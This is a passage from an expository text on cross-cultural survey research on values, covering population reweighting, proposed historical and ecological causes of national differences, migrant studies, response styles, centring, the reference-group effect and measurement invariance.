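Suppose that graduates rate self-direction 0.5 higher than non-graduates do in both country C and country D, but that D has far more of them:

| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates' average | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Graduates' average | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | 20% | 60% |
| Country average | 4.10 | 4.40 |

The country averages differ by 0.3, but people with the same education differ by only 0.1 on average between the two countries. Reweighting extends this comparison to the whole population. Researchers count each graduate in D as a third of a person (20/60) and each non-graduate as two people (80/40), which gives D the same education mix as C. D's average then falls to 0.8 × 4.1 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 4.20. The difference in education mix accounts for 0.2 of the original gap, and 0.1 remains.

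The result is this simple only because education has the same effect in both countries. If graduates in D averaged 4.8 instead, giving D the educational mix of C would leave a gap of 0.14, while giving C the mix of D would leave 0.22. Both figures are valid, but a researcher has to say which population served as the standard.

*Value Adaptation to a New Social Environment* (Rudnev, 2013) made a similar adjustment for 34 countries in the European Social Survey, using regression instead of weights. It included only people who lived in the country where they were born, and controlled for age, education and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The adjusted country scores correlated with the raw averages at 0.85 or higher. Differences in these traits therefore explain little of how European countries rank, although a correlation cannot show whether the gaps between them shrank.

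The 0.1 difference that remains between C and D may come from other traits or a translation error, so it is not yet evidence of culture. Even a true contextual effect may come from D's laws, wages or safety rather than its culture. Reweighting can also remove differences that culture caused. If people in D built more universities because they prized independent thought, the 0.2 attributed to education is partly an effect of culture.

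### Religion, history and wealth

To explain the remaining differences, researchers look for features of countries that predict their averages. Wealth is an obvious candidate, but values may also affect wealth. Schwartz (2009), in *Causes of Culture*, therefore sets three conditions for a convincing cause: it must come well before the values, there must be a plausible way for it to affect them, and they must not affect it.

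He thinks recent wealth fails these conditions, because countries' relative wealth changes faster than their relative values. Across 21 countries, scores for cultural embeddedness correlated at 0.90 with scores from about seven years earlier. (Embeddedness is the ideal of finding meaning through one's group, its way of life and its shared goals.) Income per head in 1950 accounted for only 49 per cent of the variance in income per head in 1990.

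Schwartz measured embeddedness by the average importance of 15 values, including obedience, politeness and national security, among teachers and students in 77 cultural groups from 74 countries. Egypt and Yemen scored especially high, and Switzerland and Austria especially low. He proposed five older causes:

| Proposed cause | Schwartz's explanation | Correlation with embeddedness across eight world regions |
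|---|---|---|
| Long history of state government | Schools, courts and hospitals make people less dependent on their extended family | −0.78 |
| Ethnic diversity | People identify with their own ethnic group and rely on it more | 0.69 |
| Historically Protestant | The church stressed individual salvation and responsibility | −0.67 |
| Historically Catholic | The church preserved individualist ideas and later founded schools and welfare institutions | −0.50 |
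| Historically Muslim | Religious law governs behaviour and stresses group solidarity | 0.66 |

Across the 77 groups, the five causes together accounted for 65 per cent of the variance in average embeddedness. Five unrelated predictors would account for about 7 per cent by chance. The 65 per cent applies to differences between group averages, not between individuals. If the intraclass correlation for embeddedness is 0.10, the five causes account for about 6.5 per cent of the differences among individuals.

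Income per head in 1985 accounted for 36 per cent of the variance on its own, but only 7 per cent once the five older causes were included. Schwartz concludes that wealth is a very weak cause, but its effect could be larger. All six predictors together account for 72 per cent of the variance, of which 7 percentage points are unique to wealth, 36 are unique to the older causes, and 29 could be due to either. If long-established states grew rich and wealth then made people less dependent on their families, some of those 29 points should be credited to wealth.

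The older causes do not fully meet Schwartz's conditions either. His ethnic diversity figures come largely from the 1990s, the same decade as most of his values data. He replies that ethnic makeup changes slowly, and that societies high in embeddedness tend to oppose immigration, which would make them less diverse rather than more. Religion raises a different problem because the 15 values include being devout and respecting tradition, so a country's religious history is bound to be somewhat related to its score. Many people would also call religion a part of culture rather than a cause of it.

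### Countries as independent cases

Neighbouring countries borrow laws, religions and customs from each other, and countries colonised by the same power inherit them from it. Denmark, Norway and Sweden share a Lutheran history and much else, so counting them as three separate confirmations that Protestantism weakens embeddedness would exaggerate the evidence. Researchers call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the nineteenth century.

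Schwartz tried to get round this problem by averaging countries into the eight regions in the table. All five correlations had the direction he expected, but with only eight regions a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant by the usual two-sided test, and only the one for state history does. He also tested the causes separately in 17 Eastern European and 17 Western European countries, where they accounted for 64 and 66 per cent of the variance. But with so few countries, four unrelated predictors would account for about 25 per cent by chance. Ethnic diversity made no significant difference in either half of Europe.

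Researchers disagree about how much to worry about the non-independence of nations. *Reply to: Controlling for non-independence of nations should not be the default choice* defends an earlier paper against critics who hold the view quoted in its title. According to the reply, most studies of why nations differ in values or economic performance do not try to correct for non-independence, and most of the corrections in use achieve little.

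### Climate and disease

Some theories trace values to the natural environment. According to parasite-stress theory, people come to favour conformity and avoid strangers where infectious disease is common, because both habits limit contagion. Other theories focus on the demands of a harsh climate or the advantages of living in cool regions with plenty of water.

Fischer (2021) tested these ideas on two sets of nationally representative samples, one of 64,491 people in 49 countries and the other of 81,991 people in 58. Respondents answered ten questions modelled on Schwartz's values. Fischer predicted each person's answers from national conditions and the person's own income and education, rather than comparing country averages. This separates the effects of national conditions from those of the makeup of each country's population. Fischer used the second set of samples to check the results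 from the first.

*Testing the parasite-stress theory of sociality* (2021) found that parasite stress did not significantly predict people's values in either the World Values Survey or the European Social Survey, contrary to earlier research on country averages. Using another estimate of parasite stress made no difference. Modernisation, by contrast, predicted values in all the paper's analyses, even after controlling for how similar the countries' cultures were, which is one way to address Galton's problem.

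Two of Fischer's ecological results were more favourable to the theories. People in cool-water regions rated self-transcendence higher. Climate was also related to values, but the relationship depended on education. Fischer interprets this to mean that educated people can treat a demanding climate as a challenge. If so, the same environment affects graduates and non-graduates differently, and the size of its effect on a country's average values depends on the proportion of graduates.

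People in richer countries were more open to change, and so were richer people within a country. People in richer countries also placed more value on self-transcendence, or concern for others. Within a country, however, richer people valued it less and were more interested in power and achievement.

Differences in income mix can hide part of a difference in values between countries. Suppose that rich people rate self-transcendence 0.2 lower than their poorer compatriots, and that they make up 20 per cent of one country and 60 per cent of another. The larger share of rich people would by itself make the second country's average 0.08 lower (0.4 × 0.2). If that average is instead 0.10 higher, people at the same income level must rate self-transcendence 0.18 higher in the second country than in the first. Reweighting the two countries to the same income mix would therefore widen the gap from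 0.10 to 0.18.

### Whether values change as countries grow richer

Rich and poor countries differ in their values, but a country's values won't necessarily change as it grows richer. Over six rounds of the European Social Survey, differences in wealth between countries predicted people's values, but most changes in a country's wealth over time did not. One explanation is that wealth and values both depend on something older, such as religion or the history of the state.

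Another possible explanation is that wealth changes values slowly. If Inglehart is right that people form their values in adolescence, a country's average changes mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Six rounds of a survey held every two years cover about a decade. If a sixth of adults are replaced in that time, and the newcomers score 0.3 higher than the people they replace, the average rises by only 0.05, which a survey could easily miss. The European result is therefore evidence against a quick response to economic growth, but not against one that takes generations.

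The World Values Survey, which covers a longer period, asked the same 40 questions in all seven waves between 1981 and 2022, and 76 countries took part in at least two waves. Country averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on those about tolerance and obedience. The standard deviation of the country averages rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on whether euthanasia is, and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first survey and its latest, the share of people who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

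The survey added more varied countries as it grew, which by itself would increase the spread in average values. But a fixed set of 33 countries, each surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, also moved apart between the 1990s and 2000s. There was no significant change between the 2000s and 2010s, so the divergence may have slowed or stopped. This divergence is compatible with the stable rankings that Schwartz reports, because gaps can widen while every country keeps its place.

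The effect of wealth varied from place to place. Between 2000 and 2020, income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. We cannot tell why from two places alone, especially as Hong Kong had passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997. But wealth's effect also varied across a wider set of countries. Richer European countries were further from the world's typical values than poorer European ones, whereas in Asia and Africa wealth made no significant difference to this distance.

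Canada and Hong Kong moved in the same direction but ended up further apart. Norms may behave similarly. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of daily life, and found that societies still differed even as norms generally became more permissive.

While values diverged across the world as a whole, neighbouring countries became more alike. With wealth and other national differences held constant, the standardised coefficient for the association between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh (0 means no association). The early figure is uncertain because the first wave included only 11 countries, compared with 52 in the seventh. Countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values, even when they differed in wealth.

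In these surveys, country averages moved apart, while disagreement within countries showed no general trend, rising in some and falling in others. The between-country share of variance on these questions has therefore probably increased, contrary to Greenfield's prediction that the within-country share has grown. But many of the 40 questions concern particular issues such as divorce and abortion, and the trend may be different for Schwartz's ten basic values.

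### Migrants

Countries change slowly, but a migrant's surroundings change within days, so researchers can compare migrants with people in both their old and new countries to see whether values depend on upbringing or present surroundings. A woman who grew up in Poland and lives in Sweden should resemble the Poles who stayed if her upbringing fixed her values, and the Swedes if her values depend on where she lives now.

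Studying migrants between only one pair of countries is not enough, because the Poles who move to Sweden, for example, may differ from other Poles. With many origins and destinations, researchers can compare Poles in Sweden with Poles in Spain, who share a country of birth, and with Italians in Sweden, who share a country of residence. They can make all these comparisons at once with a cross-classified model, which divides the variance in migrants' values into parts for country of birth, country of residence and everything else.

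Rudnev (2014), in *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants*, applied this model to five rounds of the European Social Survey and found that migrants' values were more closely related to where they lived than to where they were born. His earlier working paper gives the figures. It covers 11,220 people who were living in one of 34 countries and had been born in another, 9,372 of whom entered the main analysis:

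| Value | Variance between countries of birth | Variance between countries of residence |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 2% | 12% |
| Conservation | 2% | 14% |
| Self-transcendence | 2% | 6% |
| Self-enhancement | 2% | 5% |
| Self-expression | 4% | 25% |

The difference between the two columns is statistically significant for every value except self-enhancement. Rudnev also used the adjusted scores of native-born residents to predict migrants' values. For conservation, the coefficients were 0.91 for the country of residence and 0.30 for the country of birth. If the natives of two countries differed by 0.5 on conservation, two migrants who moved to those countries from the same birth country would typically differ by about 0.46, while two migrants who were born in those countries and moved to the same new country would differ by only 0.15.

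The result for self-expression is the largest but the least surprising. Rudnev measured it with questions that included how happy people were, how much they trusted others and whether they had signed a petition in the past year. Moving to a safer or freer country could quickly change people's answers without changing what they consider important. The results for openness and conservation are more informative because they come from Schwartz's portraits.

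Origins still mattered for every value, and their influence can last for generations. Schwartz cites Kohn and Schooler (1983), who compared American ethnic groups by when serfdom had ended in the European countries their ancestors came from. The more recently serfdom had ended, the less the group valued autonomy. Families and communities may have passed these values on long after the conditions that produced them had ended.

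### Self-selection and other doubts

People choose whether to leave and often where to go, so migrants' values may have resembled those of their new country's natives before they moved. A survey taken only once, after the move, cannot show how much their values have changed. Rudnev therefore says that his results support a change in values only if values have a negligible effect on who migrates and where they go.

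Selective migration probably has some effect, given the early fit that Bardi and colleagues found among Poles in Britain. But a general tendency for open-minded people to emigrate would not be enough to produce Rudnev's results, because it would raise migrants' openness equally in every destination. For selection to make migrants resemble natives, the most open migrants would have to settle in the most open countries, or those who fitted in badly would have to leave again. Jobs, family and language also affect where people go, which weakens this sorting.

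To separate adaptation from selection, a test needs to measure whether the distance between migrants' and natives' values shrinks with length of stay. Migrants who adapt should resemble the natives more with every year, whereas migrants who chose a country that suited them should resemble the natives from the start. In Rudnev's models, length of stay had no significant effect on any of the values, but those coefficients show only whether long-settled migrants score higher or lower overall. If migrants to Sweden become more open and migrants to a more conservative country become less so, the two changes cancel out.

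The sample also includes everyone born abroad, whatever their age on arrival. Someone who moved to Sweden at three went to school there, so a resemblance to Swedes would be evidence of early socialisation. Rudnev controls for age and length of stay, but in a model that includes Sweden only as the country of residence, some of the effect of this upbringing will still appear as an effect of living there now.

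Border changes also make the data harder to interpret. About a fifth of the migrants (2,376) were born in Russia, and 1,114 people in the whole sample lived in Estonia. Many people who moved from Russia to Estonia did so when both belonged to the Soviet Union, so their countries of birth and residence once shared a government, a school system and an official ideology.

Finally, migrants answer the questionnaire in the country where they now live, and often in its language. If the Swedish translation raises everyone's score for self-direction, including the scores of Poles in Sweden, the increase appears in the model as an effect of living there.

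## How answering habits distort value scores

A bad translation is only one way in which a questionnaire can make two countries look different. People also have habits in using rating scales, and these vary from country to country. Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, describe three of these response styles:

- Acquiescence is the tendency to agree (or, in some people, to disagree) with statements whatever they are about. It moves all of a person's ratings up or down.
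- Extreme responding is the tendency to choose the ends of the scale. Other people keep to the middle.
- Socially desirable responding is the tendency to give answers that will win approval. Some people do this deliberately, while others sincerely believe the flattering picture.

Only socially desirable responding depends on the content of the question. A man who wants to look good will probably overstate how much he values kindness and understate how much he values power, whereas an acquiescent man, who tends to agree with any statement, will overstate both.

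Researchers can detect acquiescence by including statements with opposite meanings. A pupil who agrees with both "mathematics is fun" and "mathematics is boring" is probably agreeing out of habit. Schwartz's questionnaires have no such pairs, because every item presents a value as something a person might care about. A series of high ratings may therefore come from acquiescence, extreme responding or real enthusiasm.

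### How much the habits vary between countries

If people in some countries agree more with statements regardless of their content, those countries should score high even on scales that have nothing else in common. Fischer and colleagues collected country averages on 18 measures of things as varied as anxiety, self-esteem and fairness at work. The average correlation between two measures was only 0.10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.15. If the measures share only answering habits, those habits account for about a tenth of the differences between country averages on a typical scale.

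*Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys* (He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues, 2014) found a more consistent habit than Fischer and colleagues did. It calculated how readily people in each country agreed with statements in nine data sets from large international surveys. The combined index had a reliability of 0.87, which by the Spearman-Brown formula implies an average correlation of about 0.43 between any two data sets. Using estimates for missing countries may have made the data sets look more alike than they were. The two studies also measured different things, since the 2014 study tried to isolate the habit of agreeing, while Fischer and colleagues looked for its effect on ordinary scores. A habit can be a lasting feature of a country and still have little effect on most of its average scores.

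To score 42 countries on socially desirable responding, He and colleagues combined 158 publications and theses that had used the Marlowe-Crowne scale, which asks about admirable but rare behaviour. Countries with more acquiescence also tended to have more socially desirable responding (the correlation was 0.48), and both were more common in poorer countries. Acquiescence had a correlation of −0.55 with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, and socially desirable responding had one of −0.66.

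Less is known about extreme responding. Some researchers link it to cultures that prize sincerity over modesty, but Mayer and Siegenthaler (2017) describe the results as mixed in *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Styles in the Value of Children Study*.

Answering habits also vary within countries. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, estimated how much of the variance in ratings of the European Social Survey's 21 portraits came from differences in people's general level of rating. The share ranged from 12 per cent in Belgium in 2006 to 32 per cent in Turkey in 2008. Older and less educated people tend to acquiesce more, so a country with many of them may have higher raw scores for every value even if its people don't hold those values more strongly.

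Acquiescence can raise or lower the ICC, the share of variance that lies between countries. Suppose a value has a between-country variance of 0.10 and a within-country variance of 0.90, and acquiescence is unrelated to it. If acquiescence adds 0.10 between countries and 0.20 within them, the ICC rises from 0.10 to 0.15 (0.20 / 1.30). If it adds 0.02 between countries and 0.28 within them, the ICC falls to 0.09 (0.12 / 1.30). Acquiescence makes countries look more different only if its own ICC is higher than the value's.

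### What centring removes

The table shows what centring, or subtracting each person's average rating, does to three people's answers:

| Person | Benevolence, security, power | Average | Centred ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 5, 3, 1 | 3 | +2, 0, −2 |
| David | 6, 4, 2 | 4 | +2, 0, −2 |
| Elena | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | +1, 0, −1 |

David rates every value one point higher than Carla does, and centring removes this difference. Elena ranks the values in the same order as Carla but stays nearer the middle of the scale, and centring does not remove that difference. Dividing each person's centred ratings by their standard deviation would make all three people's scores identical. But if Elena's preferences really are milder than Carla's, dividing would erase a true difference.

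Centring does not remove socially desirable responding either. If Elena wanted to appear kind and unassuming, she might raise benevolence to 5 and lower power to 1. Her centred scores would then match Carla's.

He and colleagues tested the effect of centring on country averages from the Schwartz Value Survey, using data from 73 countries. They subtracted each country's average rating from its scores on Schwartz's seven cultural dimensions, then correlated the raw and centred scores with the two habits:

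| Dimension | Acquiescence, raw | Acquiescence, centred | Social desirability, raw | Social desirability, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 0.20 | −0.36 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Embeddedness | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Hierarchy | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Mastery | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Affective autonomy (enjoying life) | 0.08 | −0.27 | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| Intellectual autonomy (independent ideas) | 0.04 | −0.46 | −0.28 | −0.40 |
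| Egalitarianism | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.18 |

Before centring, countries with more acquiescent respondents scored higher even on opposed dimensions such as hierarchy and egalitarianism, which suggests that acquiescence was inflating both scores. Centring reduced the average share of variance associated with acquiescence from 18.9 to 10.5 per cent, but the share associated with social desirability rose from 10.0 to 13.9 per cent.

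After centring, acquiescent countries still scored higher on embeddedness, and they now scored lower on intellectual autonomy. These remaining correlations are harder to interpret. People who care about fitting in may also be more willing to agree with an interviewer. If so, the correlations reflect a real difference in values that centring has revealed.

### The cost of centring

Centred scores must add up to zero, so one value's score can rise only if others fall. Suppose a woman rates benevolence, achievement and hedonism at 3 each, then has a child and raises benevolence to 6. Her centred scores change from 0, 0, 0 to +2, −1, −1. The lower achievement score correctly shows that achievement now matters less to her relative to benevolence, but it wrongly suggests that she cares less about achievement than she did before. Mayer and Siegenthaler call this the "fixed pie" effect.

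The same constraint creates negative correlations. If k values have equal variances and their centred scores add up to zero, the average correlation between two of them has to be

−1 / (k − 1)

After centring, the average correlation between values is only about −0.11 with ten values, but −0.50 with three. Mayer and Siegenthaler cite a rule of thumb that centring is suitable when a questionnaire measures more than ten things that correlate below 0.30. Schwartz's ten values are on the borderline.

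Strack and Dobewall object that the constraint can make a theory look better supported than it is. Schwartz's theory predicts a conflict between "growth" values, such as universalism and self-direction, and "protection" values, such as security and power. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz had centred all 21 portraits, averaged five growth portraits and seven protection portraits, and found correlations between the two averages ranging from −0.7 to −0.4 across European countries. But centring alone would produce a correlation of −0.40 if people's answers to the 21 portraits were unrelated and equally variable, so the weakest of these correlations is not evidence of a conflict. Strack and Dobewall estimated the general level of rating separately instead of subtracting it, and found that the opposition between growth and protection accounted for 22 per cent of the variance in Austria in 2002 but only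 2 per cent in Turkey in 2008.

In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) found advantages to both centred and raw ratings. Centred ratings gave a more regular circle of values and a better fit in multidimensional scaling. But raw ratings also produced the circle with unfolding, a method that maps people as well as values and places people near the values they rate highly. The map needed one extra dimension, and people's positions along it corresponded to their average ratings. Researchers can therefore keep people's general level of rating while separating it from the circle.

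Researchers could avoid ratings by asking people which of two values matters more. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues, in *On the relative importance of personal values*, used computerised comparisons like this to test Schwartz's theory, because the usual questionnaires never ask about relative importance directly. Acquiescence has little effect on such choices, since there is no statement to agree with. The method takes longer, though, with 45 pairs for ten values and 171 for nineteen. One value's score can still rise only if another's falls, as with any method that measures priorities.

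### Whether the habits are errors

Subtracting a person's average rating is safe only if the average tells us nothing about their values. Schwartz argues that people can differ in which values they prefer but not in how many they have. Fischer and colleagues doubt this and suggest that the average partly measures motivation. In countries with higher average ratings across all of Schwartz's values, workers also felt more obliged to stay with their employers (0.70) and identified with them more strongly (0.43). However, the commitment scores also come from rating scales, so acquiescence would raise both sets of scores.

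Comparing answers with behaviour is a better check. In a marketing study cited by He and colleagues, people in Southern Europe reported liking products more, and being more likely to buy them, than people in Western Europe did. Their purchases showed no corresponding difference, so the higher ratings probably reflected answering habits. Researchers seldom have such behavioural records to compare with ratings of security or tradition.

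Differences in wealth make these distortions harder to correct. When He and colleagues controlled for the Human Development Index, most correlations between answering habits and values became small. The correlation between social desirability and embeddedness, for example, fell from 0.56 to 0.13 in their main analysis. Poorer countries may score high on embeddedness partly because people there give more socially approved answers. Or poverty may encourage both embeddedness and the habit of seeking approval, in which case correcting for the habit would remove part of a real difference in values.

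Mayer and Siegenthaler asked mothers and adolescents from 16 cultural groups about family values, including whether children should obey their parents. Culture accounted for 23 per cent of the variance in the raw scores. They then adjusted for response styles using answers to 12 largely unrelated questions, which avoids forcing the family ratings to add up to zero. Culture's share fell to between 8 and 15 per cent among mothers and between 15 and 19 per cent among adolescents, depending on the adjustment method.

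Most groups kept roughly the same rank, and German mothers came last under every method. But Russian mothers moved from twelfth to first when the correction also allowed for extreme responding. If people in societies that tend to agree with survey statements also feel strongly about family, the larger corrections remove some of the real difference. The results are therefore better read as a range than as proof that answering habits produced more than half of the cultural difference.

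### The reference-group effect

People may also judge themselves by comparison with those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call the resulting distortion the reference-group effect. (A Likert scale is a rating scale, such as one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) They illustrate it with height. If the average man is about 173 cm tall in one country and 183 cm in another, a man of 175 cm in the first may call himself tall, while a man of 180 cm in the second may call himself short. Comparing their answers would wrongly suggest that the first man is taller.

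The effect can be modelled by supposing that people subtract a fraction f of their country's average from their true score:

report = true score − f × country average

Because a true score is the country average plus a personal deviation, this is the same as

report = (1 − f) × country average + personal deviation

If an answering habit shrinks the differences between country averages by a fraction f but leaves personal deviations from those averages unchanged, the between-country variance is multiplied by (1 − f)². Suppose the true ICC, the share of total variance that lies between countries, is 0.30, with variances of 0.30 between countries and 0.70 within them. If f is one half, the between-country variance falls to 0.075, and the observed ICC is 0.075 / 0.775, or about 0.10.

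| Fraction of the country average subtracted (f) | Observed ICC if the true ICC is 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 |

An artefact can therefore hide cultural differences as well as create them. Centring would not reveal these hidden differences, because if everyone in a country cares about tradition, people there will understate their own attachment to tradition in particular, not lower their ratings in general. A larger sample would not help either, since every new respondent would use the same standard.

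Many scholars describe East Asians as more collectivistic than North Americans, but only 42 of 76 published comparisons of questionnaire scores went in the expected direction, not significantly more than the 38 expected by chance. When Heine and colleagues showed 14 academic specialists on Japan the 23 statements in a popular questionnaire, however, the majority view on every statement matched the usual description. The specialists had spent an average of 24 years in Japan and 26 in North America. They may still have shared a stereotype, as critics of the usual description would argue.

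Heine and colleagues then gave the questionnaire three times to 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada, once in its ordinary form, once with "compared to most Japanese" added to the statements, and once with "compared to most North Americans". The expected cultural differences were larger when participants compared themselves with the other culture. This shows that the choice of comparison affects answers, but the new wording also encourages people to use their stereotypes of the other nation.

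Their final study avoids that objection. People of different cultural backgrounds living in one country, who presumably compare themselves with similar people, differed more in collectivism than people living in different countries did. *How are personality judgments made?* provides experimental support from outside cultural research. It found the same dependence on comparison whether people used a seven-point scale, a 990-point task or a choice between two options, so changing the scale is unlikely to solve the problem.

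People may compare themselves with something other than their compatriots. Heine and colleagues suggest that Hofstede found clear national differences because IBM employees in every country compared themselves with the same standard, the company's management style. People may also compare themselves with others of their own age or sex. If women judge their benevolence against other women and men against other men, surveys will also understate the difference between the sexes.

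### Testing whether standards differ

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Suppose people in two countries rate their own conscientiousness at 4 on average, and also rate a character who finishes most tasks on time but sometimes forgets appointments. If people in the first country give her a 3 and people in the second give her a 4, the first group has the stricter standard. They rate themselves one point above her, while the second group rate themselves level with her.

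The correction works only if people everywhere understand the character in the same way and judge her by the standard they apply to themselves. It would give the wrong result for someone who judges strangers more leniently than themselves.

Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries*, asked people to rate themselves and 30 fictional characters. Ratings of the characters were similar in all 21 countries, and correcting for the small differences hardly changed how the countries ranked. This is good evidence against large differences between countries in standards for conscientiousness. But conscientiousness is a personality trait, and people may agree more easily on what counts as being punctual than on what counts as caring a great deal about tradition.

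*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* tested for this effect in people's ratings of their own social status. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, those in rich countries would rate their status no higher than those in poor countries. In two international surveys, they rated it much higher. This is evidence against an f close to 1 but not against a partial effect, because in the model above, an f of one half everywhere would halve the gaps between countries without changing their order or how strongly their averages correlate with national wealth. The preprint therefore goes too far in concluding that people interpret the scale in the same absolute way everywhere.

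Concrete questions may reduce the problem. Heine and colleagues cite a study by Peng, Nisbett and Wong in which Chinese and American ratings of values had almost no relation to the predictions of experts on the two cultures. When the researchers measured the same values with concrete scenarios, the results agreed with the experts' predictions. People are less able to apply a private standard when asked what to do if a parent objects to a marriage than when asked how important obedience is.

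### Valuing what is missing

Another explanation Peng and colleagues offered for the mismatch is that people may rate something as important because they lack it. Singaporean Chinese were more likely than Americans to value "choosing own goals", and Americans were more likely to value humility. A reader who took these ratings at face value might conclude that Singapore was the freer society and America the humbler one.

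The GLOBE project, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies, asked managers how things are in their society (practices) and how they should be (values). On most of GLOBE's nine dimensions the two were negatively correlated, which is surprising because one might expect societies to practise what they value. Acquiescence cannot explain this, because people who agree with everything would give high ratings to both.

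One possible explanation, familiar to economists, is that people want more of something when they have little of it. A thirsty person will pay more for a glass of water than someone who has just drunk three, though both need water equally. Similarly, a manager whose society plans carefully for the future may see little need for more planning, while a manager in a disorganised society wants much more. If "should be" ratings measure this wish for more, they will be high where the thing being rated is scarce. The wording of GLOBE's questions may encourage such answers, since people naturally judge how things should be by thinking about how they are.

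Scarcity could reverse the order of countries' scores, whereas the reference-group effect in the model above only brings the scores closer together. But scarcity does not always have this effect on ratings. In a study by Vauclair and colleagues, students valued openness more in countries where students thought society expected it, although what a society expects is not the same as what its people do.

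Ratings that respond to scarcity also may not be wrong. In Inglehart's theory, an insecure person's concern for security is a real value, and such a person may well give up some freedom to get it. If so, the rating accurately reflects their priorities. But it would be a mistake to infer that the country is secure, or that its people would still put security first after a generation of peace.

### Fischer and Schwartz's conclusion about artefacts

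Fischer and Schwartz say they ruled out response styles and reference-group effects as explanations for their results, including the broad agreement between countries. The case for ruling out response styles is stronger than the case for ruling out reference-group effects, at least for acquiescence, because correcting for acquiescence usually reduces the differences between countries, as it did in the study of family values. Such a correction would therefore tend to strengthen the finding of agreement.

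Socially desirable responding could affect that finding in another way. If people everywhere believe they ought to put kindness above power, they may report this order whatever they actually value. Comparing countries cannot detect a habit that all of them share. Using three questionnaires does not solve this problem, because all three rely on people's descriptions of themselves.

The reference-group effect is the greater threat, since it would make countries look more alike than they are. The vignettes and the status ratings suggest that it is far from complete, but neither tested Schwartz's values, so a partial effect remains possible. Running the model in reverse shows how much a partial effect would matter. If the observed ICC is 0.10, the true ICC would be 0.16 if people subtract a quarter of their country's average when they rate themselves (f = 0.25), and 0.31 if they subtract half.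 They would have to subtract two-thirds for countries to account for half of the variance.

This evidence is therefore too weak to rule out the effect, because even a moderate effect could hide a good part of the difference between countries. But only a very large one could overturn Fischer and Schwartz's rejection of the claim that culture determines values.

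## Whether questions and samples are comparable across countries

Acquiescence raises a person's ratings of every value, so centring removes most of its effect. But a bad translation may raise the ratings of only one question in one country, and centring removes almost none of that error. To find such errors, researchers test for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire relates to the underlying value in the same way in every group compared. Even when a questionnaire passes, a comparison between countries can mislead if most respondents are students in one and pensioners in the other.

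### A model of an answer

The tests assume that a person's answer depends on how strongly that person holds the underlying value:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The intercept is the part of the answer that does not depend on the value. A warmly worded portrait, for example, gets higher ratings from everyone. The loading is how far the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one point. The error is the random part of the answer.

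Suppose that people in countries A and B both hold security at 4 on average, and that a portrait has a loading of 0.8 in both. Its intercept is 1.0 in A but 1.5 in B, because the translation into B's language sounds more appealing. The average answers are

A: 1.0 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2

B: 1.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.7

The gap of 0.5 comes entirely from the wording. The European Social Survey scores security by averaging two portraits, so the gap in the final score would be 0.25 if the other portrait worked the same way in both countries.

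Unequal loadings distort relationships as well as averages. Suppose sixty-year-olds value security 0.5 units more than thirty-year-olds in both countries. If the loading is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, the older group's answers will be 0.4 higher than the younger group's in A but only 0.2 higher in B. A researcher would wrongly conclude that age matters half as much in B.

### Three levels of invariance

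| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | How people's values are organised |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How a value relates to age, opinions and so on |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

The ICC depends on country averages, so estimating it properly requires scalar invariance.

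To test for invariance, researchers fit the model to all the countries at once. They then require the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts as well, and check at each step how much worse the model fits the answers. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when the fit is good. By convention, a CFI of at least 0.90 is acceptable, and a fall of more than 0.01 when researchers add a requirement is evidence that the requirement doesn't hold.

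These tests can only compare questions with one another. They can detect if one of three security portraits gets higher ratings in B than expected from the other two. But if all three have the same loading and get ratings 0.5 too high, the model will overestimate how much people in B care about security. Passing the test therefore does not rule out acquiescence.

With two questions per value, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which question causes the problem. Researchers can't test comparability at all when a survey asks only one question per value, as the World Values Survey does. This is partly why Dülmer and colleagues decided against using that survey, which supplied Fischer and Schwartz's largest data set.

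### Results for Schwartz's questionnaires

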